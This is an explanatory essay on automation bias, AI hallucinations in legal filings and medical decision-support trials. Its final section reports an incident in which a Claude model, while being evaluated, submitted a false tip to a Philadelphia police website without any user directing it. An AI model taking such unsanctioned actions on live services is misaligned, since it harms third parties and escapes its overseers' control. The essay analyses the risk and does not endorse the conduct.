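The size of the effect is very uncertain because the 35% figure is based on only 23 decisions and has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomise perceived support, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have rated the passages more favourably because of that doubt, rather than the other way round. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with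 supporting, merely relevant and contradictory sources.

### Low rates can come from accurate systems

Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned 38 right judgements because of wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones because of right advice. The study reports a bias rate of 7%, or 38 of all 560 assessments. Time pressure did not change this rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

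In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up their correct answer in 35% of the cases where they were right and the system was wrong. Those 17 cases were only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. In the lung pathology trial, wrong AI advice led readers into error in an even smaller share, 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so readers followed it into error in a tenth of those cases. The overall rate is low mainly because the system was accurate, and it would rise if the same readers used a less accurate one.

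### Errors that people do not correct

Physicians may defer to a system because a diagnosis is difficult. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 people on a simpler task. Participants judged whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, instead of using an AI, so that they could control the errors. Each participant judged ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and the suggested figure was wrong for four of those.

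Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to type in the figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, which fits the effort explanation. Bengio and colleagues cite this result in the 2026 edition but leave out that this group's overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The group rejected fewer correct suggestions, which more than made up for the additional errors it accepted.

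Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable attitudes towards AI accepted more errors than sceptics did. Sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers measured these attitudes in a survey a week before the task, but they could not assign them at random, and fewer than half of the final participants had taken the survey. The result shows who is likely to miss errors, but not that making someone more sceptical would help.

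Participants' accuracy depended heavily on the type of error. They handled 82% of suggestions correctly when a figure was mistyped, about 77% when a figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% when they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot the error. A participant who does not understand the rules cannot tell that a suggestion breaks them, so such failures need not involve any bias towards machines. This applies to chatbots too, because people often ask them about subjects they don't know well enough to check the answer.

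### The colonoscopy study

If checking a system's answers depends on the user's skill, a system that erodes that skill makes its own errors harder to catch. As evidence, the 2026 edition says that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% after some months of AI use. The study it cites, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), shows a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth in relative terms. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

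The AI was a dedicated polyp detector, not a general-purpose system. After four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021, they used it only on certain dates. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had all performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Detection fell at all four clinics, although the size of the fall varied greatly between them, according to The Hospitalist.

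This was an observational study, and something else may have changed at the clinics during those months. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, AI exposure was still associated with lower detection. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the additional misses may have been mostly less serious growths. Such a rapid decline in such experienced people looks more like slackening attention than lost knowledge, though the study cannot distinguish the two. The study measured performance with the AI switched off, whereas Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which detection was 8.1 points higher with AI in use.

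### What helps users catch errors

Bengio and colleagues suggest giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly before they accept its answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial that combined the first idea with a warning for each case. Seventy-two physicians who had been trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

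The trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light caused the effect. Planted errors also make the test easier for the traffic light, because the other models would not be expected to make the same errors. When several models make the same mistake on their own, the light may well be green.

Enforced deliberation usually means asking people to commit to an answer before they see the system's. The order seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. But in Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered first and then had to assess every citation, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers after receiving wrong advice, though they might have abandoned more without those steps.

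*Check the box!* summarises older experiments in flight simulators. Making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, but putting them in a crew did not. People who were told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than others. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Both findings could hold if instructions reduce errors without eliminating them. Small financial rewards may do less than responsibility. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference.

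Showing users a few mistakes early on may be too weak a warning, at least when they already have firm opinions about AI. Bengio and colleagues report that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but the annotation experiment they cite found no such effect. People who saw three wrong suggestions at the start judged the later ones about as well as people who saw three right ones.

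Employers could also run "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on an AI system. A drill that plants errors in the system's output gives reviewers a reason to keep looking for mistakes, even when the system is rarely wrong. Bengio and colleagues mention the idea but report no results from it. They also point out that people often use AI because it is convenient, and that the extra checking any such measure requires reduces the time AI saves them.

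## How serious the risk is

The best public record of harm from hallucination comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a database of rulings that deal with hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the total at 712. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered".

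### Two rulings from 2026

In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a dispute over attorney fees because both sides had filed hallucinated citations. As ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* explains, each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI without checking its output and a local lawyer who signed the brief without reviewing it. The local lawyers didn't know their colleagues had used AI. The judge fined each lawyer between $1,000 and $3,500 and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years.

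In August, a Florida appeals court sanctioned a lawyer over 46 AI hallucinations in two briefs. Rothstein-Youakim (2026), in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association*, counted at least 31 in the first brief and 15 new ones in the reply brief, which he filed after the opposing bank had pointed out two of the bad citations. Most of the hallucinations attached a false claim or quotation to a real judgment. For example, the lawyer cited a case about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption as authority on the rights of good-faith buyers. The court fined him $1,000 for misusing AI and $500 for answering its order late, ordered him to pay the bank's legal fees for responding to the first brief, and referred him to the state bar.

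These are real losses of money, time and reputation, but neither ruling shows that a false citation changed who won. The Florida court let the lawyer file corrected briefs and decided the appeal on those, and his clients still lost. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that some lawyers have won despite hallucinated citations, because they were right on the merits.

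### What the counts leave out

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these totals, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is mostly limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses fake citations that no judge noticed. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October by including suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

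The trend is also uncertain. Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. But the 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, and the database held only about 712 in the last days of 2025. He therefore seems to have added more than 200 older cases after the year ended, so the latest quarters are probably incomplete too. The decline may be real, but it is likely to shrink as he finds more cases.

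Scientific references allow a better count because researchers can check all of them, including those that nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Because the 2025 references are only part of the 111 million, the rate for that year was above 0.13%, or about one in 750. Yin also found that journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of the errors. The audit did not measure how much the false references harmed people who read the papers.

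Lawyers' mistakes dominate the record of harm partly because they are easy to detect. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up a citation, and a judge who can't find the case may write a public ruling about it. Medicine has no comparable check. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, or may get worse in a way the illness would explain, and the record may not mention that the clinician consulted a chatbot. The small number of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that injuries are rare. Even in law, some errors are harder to detect than others. Rothstein-Youakim cites another court's warning that lawyers and judges are less likely to notice a misdescribed real case than a nonexistent one.

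### Fewer errors per answer, but more answers

One reason to expect less harm in future is that models make fewer errors than they did. But the total number of errors that people accept also depends on how much they use the models and how often they check:

accepted errors = uses × error rate × share of errors accepted

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
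| Uses | 1 million | 20 million |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors accepted | 50% | 60% |
| Accepted errors | 25,000 | 120,000 |
| Accepted errors per 1,000 uses | 25 | 6 |

The model's error rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but people accept almost five times as many errors, mainly because they use the model twenty times as much. They also accept a slightly larger share of its errors, since people tend to check less when errors are rare. To keep the number of accepted errors at 25,000, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

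Optimists and pessimists can therefore both be right, because each use has become about four times safer while the total number of accepted errors has grown. The risk per use matters to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot, but a court or a health service has to deal with the consequences of the total. The formula also treats every error as equally bad, so it could understate the growth in harm if people respond to better models by giving them more important work. The additional 19 million uses presumably also did people some good.

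The available data are mixed. Yin found a sharp rise in false references as the use of language models spread, even though the models were improving. Charlotin's falling counts suggest that in 2026 accuracy may have begun to improve faster than use grew, at least in court filings. A fall in fake citations may not mean that other errors are falling too, because a program can check whether a source exists more easily than whether a diagnosis or legal strategy is sound.

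### Compared with people working without AI

Counting accepted errors also leaves out the mistakes that people would have made on their own, which can be very common in primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Penda gave about half of its clinicians a tool, AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reviewed the patient's electronic record in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they made all the decisions.

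Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. When errors are this common, a tool that is sometimes wrong can still reduce them.

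Employees of Penda and OpenAI ran the study, so both companies had an interest in the result. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A randomised trial of the same tool also found that it improved records but did not show a clear benefit to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, none of them from OpenAI, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The result is compatible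 with a useful reduction in failures, no effect or a slight increase.

Better records may not mean better care, because a reviewer sees only what the clinician wrote down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in two Nigerian clinics in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Health workers examined a patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results.

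The same problem is worse in experiments with written cases, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. The best-known evidence that doctors rely on AI too little comes from such an experiment, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who were using it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) later tested ways of combining the two, but according to *AI Consilium*, clinicians who worked with AI still didn't clearly beat the AI alone. These results show that physicians left good advice unused on written cases, but not that a model would have done better in a clinic, where it would depend on someone to ask the right questions and notice physical signs such as a swollen ankle.

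Whether under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance depends on how good the advice is. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI outperformed most of them but didn't raise their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The experts considered 918 of them mostly or definitely sound, but clinicians followed only 195 in full. The experts judged 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified, and at least 634 of those were responses to sound advice. Under-reliance was therefore a much more common mistake than over-reliance in this Nairobi study, as it was among the physicians who tested the dermatology assistant CORA.

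In Nigeria, more trust in the model would have achieved little, because its recommendations were about as likely to move a health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had noted, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

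### Reliability and safety

Days after the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the report confuses reliability with safety. He thinks reliability is the wrong starting point for this discussion. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how equipment, people and organisations together produce accidents.

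Dobbe argues that a model cannot be safe or unsafe in isolation, and that making it more accurate is only one way to prevent harm. A reliable system can be unsafe, as when a government uses accurate face recognition to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation can still use them safely because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm". The report describes users who mean no harm but suffer from a malfunction they didn't foresee. He replies that the developer often could have foreseen it. A company that knows its chatbot invents facts and that people believe them can expect this to happen again, even if the customer doesn't. Focusing on what users intended or misunderstood can shift responsibility onto the people least able to prevent the failure.

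The report has a partial defence. It covers the persecuting government under malicious use, and its definition of system safety includes organisational structures and human factors. It also criticises developers for releasing products before anyone has evaluated them properly, and acknowledges that AI lacks the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees that other safety-critical fields have. Dobbe accepts much of this, but points out that system safety doesn't appear in the executive summary, where most policymakers would look.

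His point about blame is harder to answer, since the 2025 edition does name users' misconceptions as one of two causes. The strength of that point depends on the user. Courts can reasonably expect a lawyer to read the cases in a brief, because that is part of the job. They can expect less of someone without legal training, and litigants without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries in Lee's provisional count. That share suggests that many people who submit false citations would struggle to recognise them, though it is not an error rate.

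### Whether ordinary institutions can contain the damage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread about as fast as organisations can adapt to it, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, liability, professional rules and cautious adoption will contain unreliable AI much as they have contained other flawed technologies.

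Penda is a good example of cautious adoption. Before the 2025 study, it tried an earlier version of its tool, audited 100 randomly chosen cases, and found no unsafe advice. It then worked with its clinicians to adjust the alerts.

Courts have also reacted, though with less obvious success. Florida amended its rules in June 2026 so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that its authorities exist and its citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had considered a special rule on AI two years earlier and decided that existing rules were enough. In February 2026, its chief judge fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better" (Elrod, 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). Charlotin's quarterly counts have fallen since then, but he attributes most of the drop to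 better technology rather than to sanctions.

A firm's internal rules can also fail. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) describes three lawyers who signed a motion with false citations even though their firm had AI policies and had repeatedly warned staff. Professional discipline does not apply to litigants without a law licence. All these remedies work only if somebody notices the error, so they suit fake citations better than bad medical advice.

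Liability and discipline usually come after the damage, and Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 edition that AI agents give people fewer chances to step in before an error does harm. In a small example, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, while the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

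Over-reliance explains this case poorly. The model sent the tip itself, without a user believing a false statement and passing it on, and there is no sign that anyone who received the tip believed it. Anthropic arguably trusted the model too much in giving it access to live websites, but that was a decision about permissions and monitoring, not about whether to believe an answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that ordinary safeguards worked, since the tip did no known damage. The safeguards had time to work because a tip does nothing until a detective acts on it. An agent that can send payments or delete files may not leave that time, and warning users to be more sceptical would not create it. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
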